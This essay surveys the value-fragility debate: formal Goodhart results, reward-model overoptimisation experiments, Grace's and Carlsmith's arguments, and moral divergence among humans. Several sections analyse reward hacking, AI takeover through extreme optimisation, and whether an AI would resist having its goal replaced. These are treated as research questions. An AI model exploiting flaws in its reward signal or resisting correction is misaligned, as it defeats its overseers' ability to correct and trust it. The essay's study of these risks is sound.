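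Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of each result for an agent that accepts any option with a score of at least t. For heavy-tailed errors, they assume that:

- error and value are independent, and value has a finite average;
- when two errors add up to something enormous, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it;
- very high values are sufficiently rarer than very large errors, so that tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p above 1.

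In that case, as t rises, the average true value of the accepted options tends to the average over all options, so selecting harder eventually becomes no better than picking at random.

For light-tailed errors, the result again requires that the error X is independent of true value and that true value has a finite average. It also requires that true value has no upper limit and that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows, so that large errors die out faster than any exponential curve. The average true value of the accepted options then grows without limit as selection gets harder. The value of a future presumably does have a maximum, but with bell-curve errors, harder selection would similarly push true value towards it.

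Under the heavy-tailed result, the outcome is about as good as the average option, so the result's importance depends on what the options are. The average over all the ways of arranging the matter in a galaxy is presumably close to worthless, but the average of a thousand plans that sensible people drew up might be quite good.

The light-tailed result depends heavily on the error being independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues think fails in practice. They give an example in which true values follow a bell curve, and the score is exactly right for every option more than one standard deviation from the average. For the mediocre options within that range, the errors follow a bell curve with twice the spread of the true values. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Yet as the bar rises, the average true value of the accepted options does not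 grow without limit, because a very high score is much more likely to come from a mediocre option with a lucky error than from an excellent option. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, the top of the mediocre range, because the options there need the least luck to clear the bar.

### Which errors count as small

If the proxy is off by at most ε for every outcome the agent could bring about, the outcome the agent chooses falls short of the best by at most 2ε. This is because the proxy can overrate the chosen outcome by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. For example, if the error never exceeds 1 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, the agent loses at most 2 per cent of that value, however powerful it is.

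A goal that leads to ruin must therefore be badly wrong in some cases. The sum 0.51a + 0.49b was nearly right for even splits but badly wrong for a world of pure pleasure. Anyone who calls such a goal "slightly wrong" must be measuring the error differently. They may mean that the goal gives the right answer in most familiar cases, leaves out only one feature in a long list, or differs from the true goal by a few words.

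In his claim about mutating a thousand-byte description of happiness, Yudkowsky measures error in bytes, which is a poor measure of how much the goal has changed. Changing a single byte can turn a plus sign into a minus sign, while translating the whole description into another notation might change every byte without changing the goal. MIRI's comparison with a phone number has a similar weakness. One wrong digit reaches a stranger because phone companies don't give similar people similar numbers. Whether similar values have similar descriptions depends on the notation.

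Katja Grace's doubts about the thesis started a long online discussion that came to centre on how to measure the distance between two goals. One participant argued that nobody knows the right way to do this, and that two goals that seem close in a machine's representation of the world might differ disastrously for people. On this view, asking whether value is fragile means little until someone specifies the measure.

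Another participant replied that measuring distance is not enough, because fragility is a kind of sensitivity, which also depends on the process that turns a goal into an outcome. The same flawed goal might ruin the future if an unstoppable maximiser pursued it, but do little harm if people could correct it along the way. Two people can therefore agree about how flawed a goal is and still disagree about fragility, because they imagine different processes.

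The two came to agree on nearly the same model as the one with u and u′. You specify a set of errors and a set of reachable outcomes, then check whether maximising the flawed goal still gets near the best of those outcomes. This makes the question precise, but it also means value can be fragile to some errors under some processes and robust otherwise.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider goals that judge an agent only by outcomes. They measure how close such a goal is to the designer's true preferences by how many bits of information it carries about them. A robot that knows nothing about the world or the designer's preferences and acts at random probably falls over. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal might rearrange the whole world into something worth almost nothing. The researchers call an outcome catastrophic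 if it is worse than some threshold between the values of these two results.

They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal of this kind causes a catastrophe, unless the goal contains an impractically large amount of information. In the settings they have in mind, nearly all possible outcomes are worth close to nothing. That is plausible if the outcomes include every arrangement of matter, but assuming it already grants much of the strong thesis. Their threshold for a catastrophe can be as high as the value of the world before the agent acts, so a catastrophe in their sense may be far above the zero point.

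### Whether the optimisation has to be extreme

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines fragility in terms of extreme optimisation, but he also asks whether milder optimisation would be enough. A standard example in writing about AI, a mind that wants only paperclips, suggests that it would, because even a fairly relaxed pursuit of paperclips creates very little that people value. But Carlsmith points out that this goal is much more than slightly different from human values, and he worries that constantly using the example makes fragility seem more likely than it is.

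When two goals are similar, mild pursuit of either tends to lead to similar actions. One of Carlsmith's examples compares total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of wellbeing, with average utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest wellbeing per person. Today, followers of both would want to cure diseases. With unlimited power, a total utilitarian might fill the galaxies with people whose lives are barely worth living, while an average utilitarian might make a small population ecstatic. Extreme optimisation breaks correlations that hold for ordinary choices. Carlsmith therefore thinks the worry about small errors in a goal does depend on optimisation being somewhat extreme, though he leaves open how extreme.

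In the closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen, a slightly wrong goal correlates with the true one over a narrow range of options but not over a vast range. We should then expect the option that scores highest on the wrong goal to be worth only as much as a random outcome. Carlsmith doesn't think that this argument, or cases like Yudkowsky's, can yet show when to expect fragility. As an exception, he notes that someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might be fairly content with a random universe, since it would probably contain little suffering.

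A small calculation shows how moderation could help. Suppose true values follow the same bell curve as before, and the scores are exactly right except that one option in a thousand, chosen by chance, has an error large enough to put it at the top of the ranking. An agent that picks at random from the top 10 per cent of options gets an average true value of 1.74. From the top 1 per cent, it gets 2.43. From the top 0.2 per cent it gets only 1.68, and from the top 0.1 per cent it gets 0, because every option there is an error. In a model by Marklund and colleagues, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount similarly avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. It is hard to know in advance how much selection is too much.

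### Satiable goals, limits on action and respect for boundaries

Carlsmith questions the usual view that any superintelligent mind with goals would optimise in an extreme way because it would be so good at getting what it wants. Such a mind might care about how it acts as well as about results, care only about the near future, or need few resources to get most of what it wants.

A goal of the last kind is satiable. "Make at least one paperclip" leaves nearly the whole universe free for other purposes, unlike "make as many paperclips as possible". Many goals would fall between these. A mind might get 99 per cent of what it wants from a tiny share of resources but need whole galaxies for the last 1 per cent. Such a mind would have much less to gain from seizing everything, but if it did control everything, it might still use the galaxies for that last 1 per cent. A mind is therefore safely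 satiable only if no part of its goal keeps requiring more resources.

Capping a goal can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but an agent trading stocks with capped rewards would have no reason to care about huge gains or losses. If value grows in proportion to well-used resources, a satiable mind that left most stars untouched would miss most of the attainable value. Carlsmith raises the same doubt half in jest, asking whether "less optimised" is just another word for "worse". Missing most of the attainable value would support the weak fragility thesis, but the future could still be very good.

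People could instead limit what an agent may change. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if a robot holds fixed every attribute its goal omits, and the goal is right about the rest, any gain in its score is a real gain. But such a robot is hard to build, because nobody has listed the attributes it must hold fixed.

People could also keep replacing the goal. If the robot may waste resources, it might destroy something precious for a tiny gain, so the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. But if it wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, people can keep improving their situation by giving it a new goal whenever their priorities change. If it can also hold everything else fixed, suitable choices of goal lead to the best outcome. This requires a robot that doesn't resist having its goal replaced.

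Penalising an agent for departing from ordinary behaviour is less reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, an agent can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally do something that scores extremely high. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high while the penalty stays close to zero, and the true value need not improve.

A powerful mind could also give some weight to what others want. Carlsmith calls this niceness, and thinks it could easily make the fragility claim false for a given pair of agents. But the effect depends on how the mind combines its own goal with theirs. Suppose it gives 99 per cent of the weight to its own goal and 1 per cent to human values. If it multiplies the two, as in the table of proxies, it uses 1 per cent of its resources for people. If it adds them, and each grows in proportion to resources, it will probably use everything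 for its own goal.

How much value people could get from 1 per cent of all resources also depends on what they value. If value grows in proportion to resources, they would get about 1 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, which is still far more than any modest good. If value levels off early as resources grow, they might get nearly all of it.

A mind that respected boundaries could optimise as hard as it liked within its own share of the universe and leave others to run theirs. This respect might survive reflection if the mind valued others' independence for its own sake. But the mind would also need to understand independence correctly. If it thought that people remained independent as long as they agreed to everything, it could talk them into giving up their share and still believe it had respected their wishes.

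## Whether an approximate copy of human values would be good enough

A slightly wrong goal is dangerous under strong optimisation only if it is badly wrong about some outcome the optimiser could bring about. How likely that is depends on where the goal came from. The goals of Yudkowsky's three minds look like written lists with one item missing. A goal learned from millions of examples of what people like and dislike would probably go wrong in other ways.

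### Grace's comparison with faces

Katja Grace (2019) asks in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* whether a learned goal might be close enough to human values. She says the post is about her own confusions, and she offers most of its steps as guesses.

The usual examples of value's fragility involve someone who tries to describe a good future and forgets boredom or consciousness. Grace thinks this person gives up too early, and that a hundred people working on the description for a hundred years might come quite close. Hardly anyone could describe a face well enough for a computer to draw a convincing one, but software trained on many photographs can produce convincing faces. If a system learned what human flourishing looks like in the same way, from many situations, Grace expects it to get much closer than a written list would, though not all the way.

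Grace also doubts that the remaining gap would be fatal. She compares leaving consciousness out of a description of the good to forgetting that faces have nostrils. A learned model of faces makes mistakes too, but most of what it produces still looks very much like a face. She predicts that a learned goal would similarly get many features slightly wrong, rather than omit one.

Her other doubt is about how quickly a machine would gain power. The fragility argument, as she understands it, assumes that a machine takes over the world abruptly and keeps its values for ever. If its influence grows gradually, people can keep correcting it, and the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than its influence grows. Corporations and political competition already push the world in directions that few people want, while law and social pressure push back. Even if a machine's values eventually became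 permanent, she suggests, people might recognise its future as "a wondrous utopia, just not the very best wondrous utopia".

This guess contradicts the strong fragility thesis but not the weak one. It depends heavily on the comparison with faces, which several critics disputed.

### The most face-like face

Software that generates faces imitates typical ones, whereas an agent that maximises a goal looks for whatever scores highest. The equivalent test with faces would be to search for the image that a face-recognition network rates as most face-like. When researchers adjust an image to activate part of a recognition network as strongly as possible, with no other constraint on the image, they tend to get noise and strange fine patterns. One participant in the later discussion made the same point about writing, arguing that someone who wants a very good essay is looking for the best one, which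 is not the most probable one.

A similar disagreement predates modern image generators. By 2006 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then making human happiness their goal. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a recogniser good enough for a superintelligence would be more accurate than any human and would not mistake a molecule for a happy person. But even if a recogniser is highly accurate on everything people show it, we can't infer from that what it would rate highest among all possible objects.

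In the discussion of Grace's post, one commenter predicted that any maximiser would find "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them. Another thought this might be too gloomy. Researchers can construct images that completely fool a classifier, but they have to search for them, and ordinary photographs rarely have the same effect. However, maximising a score is itself a search for unusual cases, and it will find one that the score rates too highly even if nobody intends it to.

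An agent could avoid this by imitating instead of maximising. It might learn what good lives and good societies are usually like and produce more of them. Grace's comparison fits such an agent well. But the agent would have learned only from the good lives that people have lived or imagined so far, so its future might fall far short of the best feasible one, which is the kind of loss the weak thesis describes.

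### Cases unlike the ones it learned from

An approximate copy of human values would be good enough if it were approximately right everywhere. But a learner's evidence comes from human judgements, which mostly concern lives of under a century on one planet. These judgements provide little evidence about people who can copy themselves or edit their own desires, and two models that fit every human judgement to date could give completely different answers about such people. One of Carlsmith's readers suggests that there may be no clear fact about what a person's values imply in such remote cases.

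Two participants in the discussion of Grace's post disagreed about how serious this is. The more hopeful one expected a model with richer data, including touch, sound and the chance to act on the world, to learn roughly the same concept of a tree that people have. The other accepted this for trees but not for values, because people agree fairly well about what a tree is but much less about what is good, and because what someone values depends partly on how they would choose in situations that never arise.

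The two participants were asking different questions. The sceptic wanted a way to check a copy before relying on it, and compared the task to building the world's largest bridge, where an engineer would run simulations rather than trust the record of smaller bridges. The other participant was predicting whether the copy would be good enough, which is the question the fragility thesis is about. An unchecked bridge may still stand, so the sceptic's point is a reason for caution but not evidence that small errors destroy value.

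### Understanding a value and having it

After OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in 2023, some people took its sensible answers to ethical questions as evidence against the fragility argument. Matthew Barnett (2023) makes this case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Writers at MIRI had said it would be hard to specify a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. Barnett argues that GPT-4 comes close to being such a function, since anyone can describe an outcome and ask it whether that outcome is good. He concludes that this part of the problem is easier than MIRI had suggested.

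Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all that detail has to get into the system's goals, and a system can predict people's values perfectly without sharing any of them.

Others asked whether a program could simply consult GPT about what is good and then pursue the answer, which would take only a few lines of code. A critic answered that a program could get its answer from a random stranger by phone with just as little code, and that nobody thinks this would help. Defenders replied that a stranger would be slower than the machine and know less about its situation, whereas a built-in language model could have access to all the machine's information. Another participant pointed out that a better understanding of the world makes every goal easier to specify,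 including bad ones. For this to help, human values would need to become easier to specify relative to competing goals, which better understanding doesn't guarantee.

Each side conceded something. Barnett grants that specifying human values is not completely solved, that getting a system to care about them is a separate problem, and that GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares. He quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who admits that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. Yudkowsky said much the same about GPT-4. The two sides did not settle whether GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences or in some sense has them. One participant asked how anybody could be confident that it only predicts them, given how little was known about its motives.

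Most of this concerns how to get human values into a machine, and bears on fragility only indirectly. Barnett's evidence suggests that the error in a learned copy can be small, at least for ordinary questions, but the thesis is about how much value would be lost through a small error. He also takes the judgement of an average human as the standard, and considers a higher one unreasonable. Yet an average human who had to score every possible future would make some bad mistakes, and an agent that looked for the future with the highest score might well choose one that had been scored too high by mistake.

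### Optimising against a learned judge

Companies that build language models often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then adjust the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Because a reward model is a rough copy of one small part of human judgement, researchers can use it to measure how true quality changes as they optimise harder for its score.

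The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human labellers, and its scores counted as true quality. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of them for testing, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, repeated small adjustments to the model make high-scoring answers more likely.

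They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the distribution of answers had moved from the starting model's, a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Call it k. For best-of-n,

k = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 0.19 for the better of two answers, 5.9 for the best of a thousand and 10 for the best of 60,000. The true score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, the gain over the starting model's average answer fitted

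α√k − βk,

and for reinforcement learning it fitted

√k(α − β ln √k),

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The formulas make it possible to work out how quickly quality falls once it has peaked.

| Distance k, relative to the distance at the peak | Best-of-n: gain as a share of the peak gain | Reinforcement learning: gain as a share of the peak gain |
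|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 75% | 85% |
| The same | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| Nine times | −300% | −30% |

Quality falls gradually at first. Going twice the ideal distance loses between 8 and 17 per cent of the gain. If best-of-n worked best with a thousand answers, the whole gain would disappear only when choosing from about 50 billion. Under the formulas, quality then keeps falling without limit.

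Other results from the same experiments give mixed support to the strong thesis. Proxies trained on more data produced better true scores and went wrong less. A model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion did, and its true score peaked at almost the same distance, although a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence. But the fall in true score rules out the most reassuring explanation of the proxy's errors, that they were bell-curve noise unrelated to quality. With such noise, true quality would have kept rising with the proxy's score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, degrade in a similar way.

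Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and asked how much the amount of data matters. Their judge had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and their largest dataset held 300,000 comparisons. The gain grew roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, k),

where M is the number of comparisons. Past a certain point, then, further optimisation brings no further gain unless there is more data. The formula fitted well, accounting for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

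Their theoretical model explains the ceiling. Each possible answer has a true quality drawn from a bell curve, and the comparisons give no information about answers they don't include. An agent can therefore do no better than pick the best answer the comparisons cover, and the quality of that answer rises very slowly as the number of covered answers grows. The best of a thousand is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million only about 4.9. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable proxy can keep most of the attainable gain however hard the agent optimises. Their construction does this by choosing only among answers the comparisons covered. In their model, the gain from optimising an approximate copy levels off, at least if the agent keeps to those answers.

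A proxy's own scores don't show when its choices have started to get worse. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models trained on the same data were each used to pick the highest-scoring of up to 405 answers to each of a thousand prompts. The standard model scored its picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate judge rated the standard model's picks lowest.

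The true reward can also collapse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a small calculated example, with no trained network, in which the true reward starts at 0.31. Optimising for one proxy raises it to 0.68 and then drives it down towards 0.10, because the agent ends up choosing the same overrated output nearly every time. Optimising for a second proxy lowers the true reward from the start. When the optimiser could adjust only one setting, within limits, the true reward still finished at 0.60 with the first proxy, but with the second it fell to 0.04 while the proxy's score was 0.87.

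As the example shows, with enough selection from a fixed set of options, an agent always takes the one that scores highest on the proxy, so the final result depends on what that option is really worth. In the language experiments, even the highest-scoring option was an ordinary model's reply to an ordinary request. But if the options were all the ways of arranging the matter in a galaxy, the highest-scoring one could easily be worth nothing.

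The experiments also set zero at the average answer of the starting model, which is usually a sensible piece of text, whereas the fragility thesis sets it at extinction. And they involve little optimisation by cosmic standards. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a distance of 10, while singling out one particular thousand-byte file from all possible ones gives about 5,500. These measurements are decent evidence that moderate optimisation of a rough copy does more good than harm, but they don't show what happens when a mind searches through everything that physics allows.

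### Comparing models' judgements with people's

Comparing models' moral judgments with people's is a more direct way to find out how close the copies are. Before GPT-4 appeared, one forum user tried this informally by posing moral dilemmas to GPT-3. Most of its answers were ones a thoughtful person might give, such as giving five dollars to a homeless man and hiding a brother's sudden death from a mother with only days to live. The user then asked three trick questions. One stated that kicking kittens is virtuous and asked whether to kick two or four, and GPT-3 answered four.

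Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, made a more systematic comparison in a narrower area. They used real human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. Sometimes one rater served as the proxy for the others, and for some of the summaries the proxy was GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They then calculated how much human-rated quality would improve if high-scoring items became slightly more common. For small distances, the gain is roughly

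A√k + Bk,

which has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula. A depends on how well the proxy correlates with the human ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, the first term is worth about 0.22 standard deviations of quality at k = 0.1. B depends partly on how good the items with unusually high or low scores are. A proxy can therefore agree with people well on average and still lose its usefulness quickly as selection gets stricter.

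On items that Choi and colleagues had set aside, the formula predicted the gain better than simpler methods did. When they trained a language model, the gain was about half the idealised figure. They tested the formula only up to k = 0.1, which is weaker optimisation than choosing the better of two answers, and they say that strong optimisation is outside its scope.

Comparisons like these test the weak thesis better than the strong one, because they can't show which of all possible futures a model would rank first. They can still show that a model gives somewhat less weight to freedom than people do, or somewhat more to politeness, and a future built on those priorities might fall well short of the best.

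The earlier example of pleasure and discovery shows why. The goal that multiplied the two goods, weighted 60:40, kept nearly all the attainable value, while the goal that added them, weighted 51:49, kept none. Suppose a survey asks people to choose between pairs of splits, all between 40:60 and 60:40. In that range both goals always rank the split with more pleasure higher, so their rankings match people's answers equally often. Better questions about ordinary cases wouldn't distinguish the two goals, and the survey would have to include a world of pure pleasure to do so.

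Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, doubts that a copy needs to pass so severe a test. He grants for the sake of argument that optimising a not-quite-right long-term goal extremely hard would produce a roughly valueless world. But he would rather build systems that follow instructions and refuse harmful actions than systems that remake the universe to fit their own idea of the good. A system's refusals need to be right only in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He compares this with image classifiers, which people can still use even though some images fool them, and he notes that today's models carry their good behaviour over to new situations fairly well. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in machines cleverer than people. An imperfect copy of human values could therefore be good enough to guide what a system refuses to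 do, even if it is far too flawed for the system to maximise.

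## Whether people's own differences would ruin the future for one another

Other people's values are also approximate copies of one's own. Nothing in the case for fragility depends on whether the mind with the slightly wrong goal is a machine or a person. If the case is sound, people may have as much to fear from each other's ideals as from a machine's. Carlsmith works through this possibility in *An even deeper atheism*. His argument comes down to three premises:

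1. If someone optimises the future extremely hard for values slightly different from yours, the result is nearly worthless by your values.
2. Even after long reflection, most people's values would differ at least slightly from most other people's.
3. A person with enough power would optimise the future extremely hard for their own reflective values.

The first two premises imply that most people's ideal futures would be nearly worthless to most other people. The third is that anyone powerful enough would try to create their own ideal future.

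Carlsmith doesn't believe this conclusion. He thinks plenty of people would do far better than a mind that wants only paperclips. But he notices that the reasoning is hard to limit. A person's values may shift a little when they read a book, fall in love or get indigestion. If every slight difference in values ruins the future, people can't trust even their own later selves with it.

An argument with an absurd conclusion usually has a false premise. To avoid this conclusion, one can deny that people's reflective values differ in ways that matter, or weaken the claim about the effects of slight differences. One could also accept the conclusion and argue that it is less absurd than it looks.

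### Why people's ideals might differ

Yudkowsky thinks a future without boredom or without contact with reality would be worth nothing. But some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with such a future, and many participants in the experience-machine studies chose the machine in at least some versions. If these people kept their views after reflection, Yudkowsky would have to rate the futures they built no higher than a universe of paperclips.

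Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track for a while and then split towards opposite ends of the region. Religious believers and utilitarians agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. But Alexander suggests that utilitarianism taken to its extreme would mean a universe full of drugged rats, and religious morality taken to its extreme would mean people singing God's praises for ever. Even closely related theories can split, since classical utilitarians want as much bliss as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering and could be satisfied with an empty universe.

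Reflection might not make people's values converge. Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions correct a machine's false beliefs, but that nothing similar corrects its goals. A machine that resolves conflicts among its wants could therefore end up with almost any goals. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument doesn't apply to humans, whose wants are also muddled. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so even two people with identical characters could want incompatible futures.

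### Accepting the conclusion

The conclusion is easier to accept when we remember how rarely the question comes up. People live peacefully beside neighbours whose ideal universe they would hate, because laws, rival powers and mutual dependence stop any neighbour from building it. Carlsmith suggests that much of the fear of powerful machines is a fear of anyone having unlimited power, and so concerns the balance of power as much as values.

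Some of his readers do accept it. In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a thread of replies to Carlsmith, one commenter says that giving part of the future to an average person's reflective values is worth nothing to them, the same as giving it to a paperclip maximiser. Another wouldn't trust even their present self with unlimited power, because power corrupts and because they can only reason well among equals. That is a good reason to distrust dictators, but it is about what power does to a person's values and would hold even if value were not fragile.

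A critic in the same thread objects that if it were bad for someone to share the world with more agents who have different values, ordinary population growth would be bad for them too, since every newcomer reduces their share of power. The critic doubts that people would be better off, even selfishly, in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. Another commenter replies that most people care about others to some extent and that people's concerns overlap in ordinary life. For example, hardly anyone wants to remove the oxygen from the air. Carlsmith's argument is about what one person would do with every galaxy, so the comparison with population growth doesn't refute it.

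The zero point is a bigger problem for anyone who accepts the conclusion. A kind and thoughtful stranger might care slightly more about pleasure than you do and slightly less about knowledge, and after long reflection might fill the galaxies with people who flourish by those standards. If the strong fragility thesis covers differences of this kind, it implies that you should regard this future as hardly better than extinction, but few people would. The weak thesis requires only that the stranger's future be worth a small fraction of your own ideal, which is much easier to believe.

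### Expecting people to agree

Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) treats most moral disputes between humans as the result of mistakes about a shared subject. He compares a person's morality to a short program with a very long output, and the person can easily be wrong about that output. In his example, Bob thinks abortion is wrong and Sally disagrees. Bob might have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of, be confused about consciousness and therefore about what makes someone a person, or still be influenced by a religious upbringing he has since rejected. Without these errors, he and Sally might agree.

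A mind that wants paperclips and a mind that wants pencils share no subject that either could be wrong about. Yudkowsky thinks it would be extreme to say the same of two humans. He argues that even a psychopath shares a moral frame with other people if, when fully informed, the psychopath would take a pill that cured the condition.

Several commenters doubted this. One suspected that many ordinary people would take a pill that turned them into psychopaths, at least if doing so had few social consequences. Another described long moral conversations that ended when both sides agreed that their premises differed too much to continue.

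Yudkowsky's Bob is willing to treat his dispute with Sally as a real disagreement if what they mean by "right" is similar "up to the third decimal place". That is close enough for an argument about abortion. If their value functions were that close for every possible future, each would also lose almost nothing if the other took charge of the future. But a close match on familiar questions alone wouldn't guarantee this.

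People's ideals might also stay close because of what Carlsmith calls niceness. One of his readers points out that I may partly want you to get what you want, however strange our other wishes become.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are sceptical of this hope in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They compare it to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be a best friend for ever, since reflection might change both people enormously. They also ask a demanding question about agreement in general: under reasonably good conditions, would most people with power come to an accurate view of what makes a future good, and want to act on it? They think this unlikely, though they don't give a probability.

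Their main reason is that present agreement is shallow. People with very different goals all want health and wealth, because both are useful for almost anything. With better technology, people could pursue their final goals directly, and a life designed for the most pleasure would look less and less like one designed to satisfy the most preferences. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it.

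People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may not have had time to move far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time. A hundred times as much reflection would then leave them ten times as far apart. But this model assumes much of what is in dispute, because a random walk has no tendency towards any particular view. If good arguments lead people towards the same conclusions, further reflection could bring them closer.

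Whether such a pull exists depends partly on whether there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, people might all discover them and still not care, since the truth could be strange and demanding. If there aren't, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect different people to reach the same views through reflection. To do so, even two committed classical utilitarians would have to agree about what pleasure is, which kinds of brain produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best.

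They don't expect wealth or clever advisers to settle the matter either. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might ask a superintelligent adviser only how to pursue the goals they already have. Very rich people might run out of selfish uses for their money and turn to altruism, but billionaires currently give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return.

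*Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) summarises the essay and answers critics. A commenter, OscarD, is more hopeful about moral progress, arguing that people who are safe and comfortable have more energy for ethics, and that a few people who really want to know what is good might slowly persuade everyone else. Moorhouse replies that ethics has to compete with everything else rich people can do with their time, and that the most persuasive moral ideas may not be the truest. OscarD answers that even if truth made no difference to how well an idea spread, people looking for the truth would still push society gently in the right direction.

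Moorhouse and MacAskill also question the middle position that humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or machines. If nothing outside human nature leads people to the same values, they think human nature is too weak to produce such precise agreement. If something does, such as the force of the arguments or the felt goodness of certain experiences, it might well lead other minds to those values too. So they think it more likely that either hardly anyone would converge or a wide range of minds would. This is a problem for anyone who thinks value is extremely fragile but trusts humans in particular.

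Moorhouse and MacAskill give two reasons to resist the idea that, if hardly anyone would converge, seeking power for oneself is the only way to get a good future. First, an ordinary person in such a world who multiplied their power a hundredfold would still control almost nothing. Second, the future is already much more promising if many minds converge, so the same person could do more good in that case by making a good outcome slightly more likely.

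### Weakening the thesis

How much people lose from one another's ideals depends on how they differ. Suppose Ruth and Omar each want to divide one unit of resources between pleasure and discovery. The table shows what Omar's ideal future is worth to Ruth, as a share of the worth of her own.

| How Ruth and Omar value pleasure and discovery | What Omar's ideal is worth to Ruth |
|---|---|
| Both multiply them, with weights of 60:40 for Ruth and 40:60 for Omar | 92% |
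| Both multiply them, with weights of 90:10 and 10:90 | 17% |
| Both add them, with weights of 60:40 and 40:60 | 67% |
| Both add them, with weights of 90:10 and 10:90 | 11% |
| Ruth multiplies them with equal weights, and Omar adds them with weights of 51:49 | 0% |
| Each values only one exact kind of pleasure, and the kinds differ | 0% |

When Ruth and Omar disagree only about how much each good matters, a fair amount of value survives, even if they disagree strongly. The value can all be lost if they disagree about whether both goods are essential, or about what counts as a good. The loss can also be one-sided. If Ruth multiplies the goods and Omar adds them, his ideal is worthless to her, but hers is worth 98 per cent as much to him as his own.

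Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians splitting into factions over slightly different conceptions of the perfect pleasure, as in the last row. But a hedonist who gave no value to intense joy of a slightly different kind would be strange. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, for the same resources, most experiences may be worth less than half as much as the best ones. On that view, the hedonist might lose most of the attainable value in another faction's future. This would support the weak thesis, but the future would still contain a great deal of joy.

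The most reasonable response is therefore to weaken the thesis. Some slight differences would ruin the future for the person on the losing side, but others would do little harm, and many real disagreements between people seem to be about how much things matter. The weaker thesis also fits Yudkowsky's original claim, which never covered every loss. But it no longer lets anyone infer that a machine's future would be worthless just because its values differ slightly from ours. Carlsmith similarly argues that if small differences between humans are fairly harmless, that is some evidence about how much harm small differences do in machines.

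### Sharing the future

All of this assumes that one person ends up in charge of everything. One of Carlsmith's readers imagines a world where everyone wants plenty of tasty food for themselves and nobody minds if others starve. Each person's goal is as worthless to the others as making paperclips, yet they could all agree to build a machine that feeds everyone.

A simple calculation shows the effect of sharing. Suppose two parties each care only about their own projects, and their values are linear in resources, so that twice the resources bring twice the value. A party that controls everything scores 1.

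- If one party rules alone, it gets 1 and the other gets 0.
- If they split the resources equally and go their separate ways, each gets 0.5.
- If they find a use of resources that is 80 per cent as good for each party as its own favourite use, and devote everything to it, each gets 0.8.

An equal split is no better on average than tossing a coin to decide who rules, but it removes the risk of getting nothing. The joint project is better for both groups than the split. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, one group cares only about bliss and another cares mainly about wisdom, and together they might create people who are both very blissful and very wise.

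In *Moral Trade* (2015), Toby Ord defines moral trade as an exchange that leaves both sides thinking that the world is better or that they have met their moral obligations better. The gains can be far larger when the parties want different kinds of things. For example, one group might turn the Milky Way into a pleasant, familiar sort of utopia while a group of total utilitarians settles all the other galaxies it can reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. A group that loved wilderness could likewise keep its own share wild.

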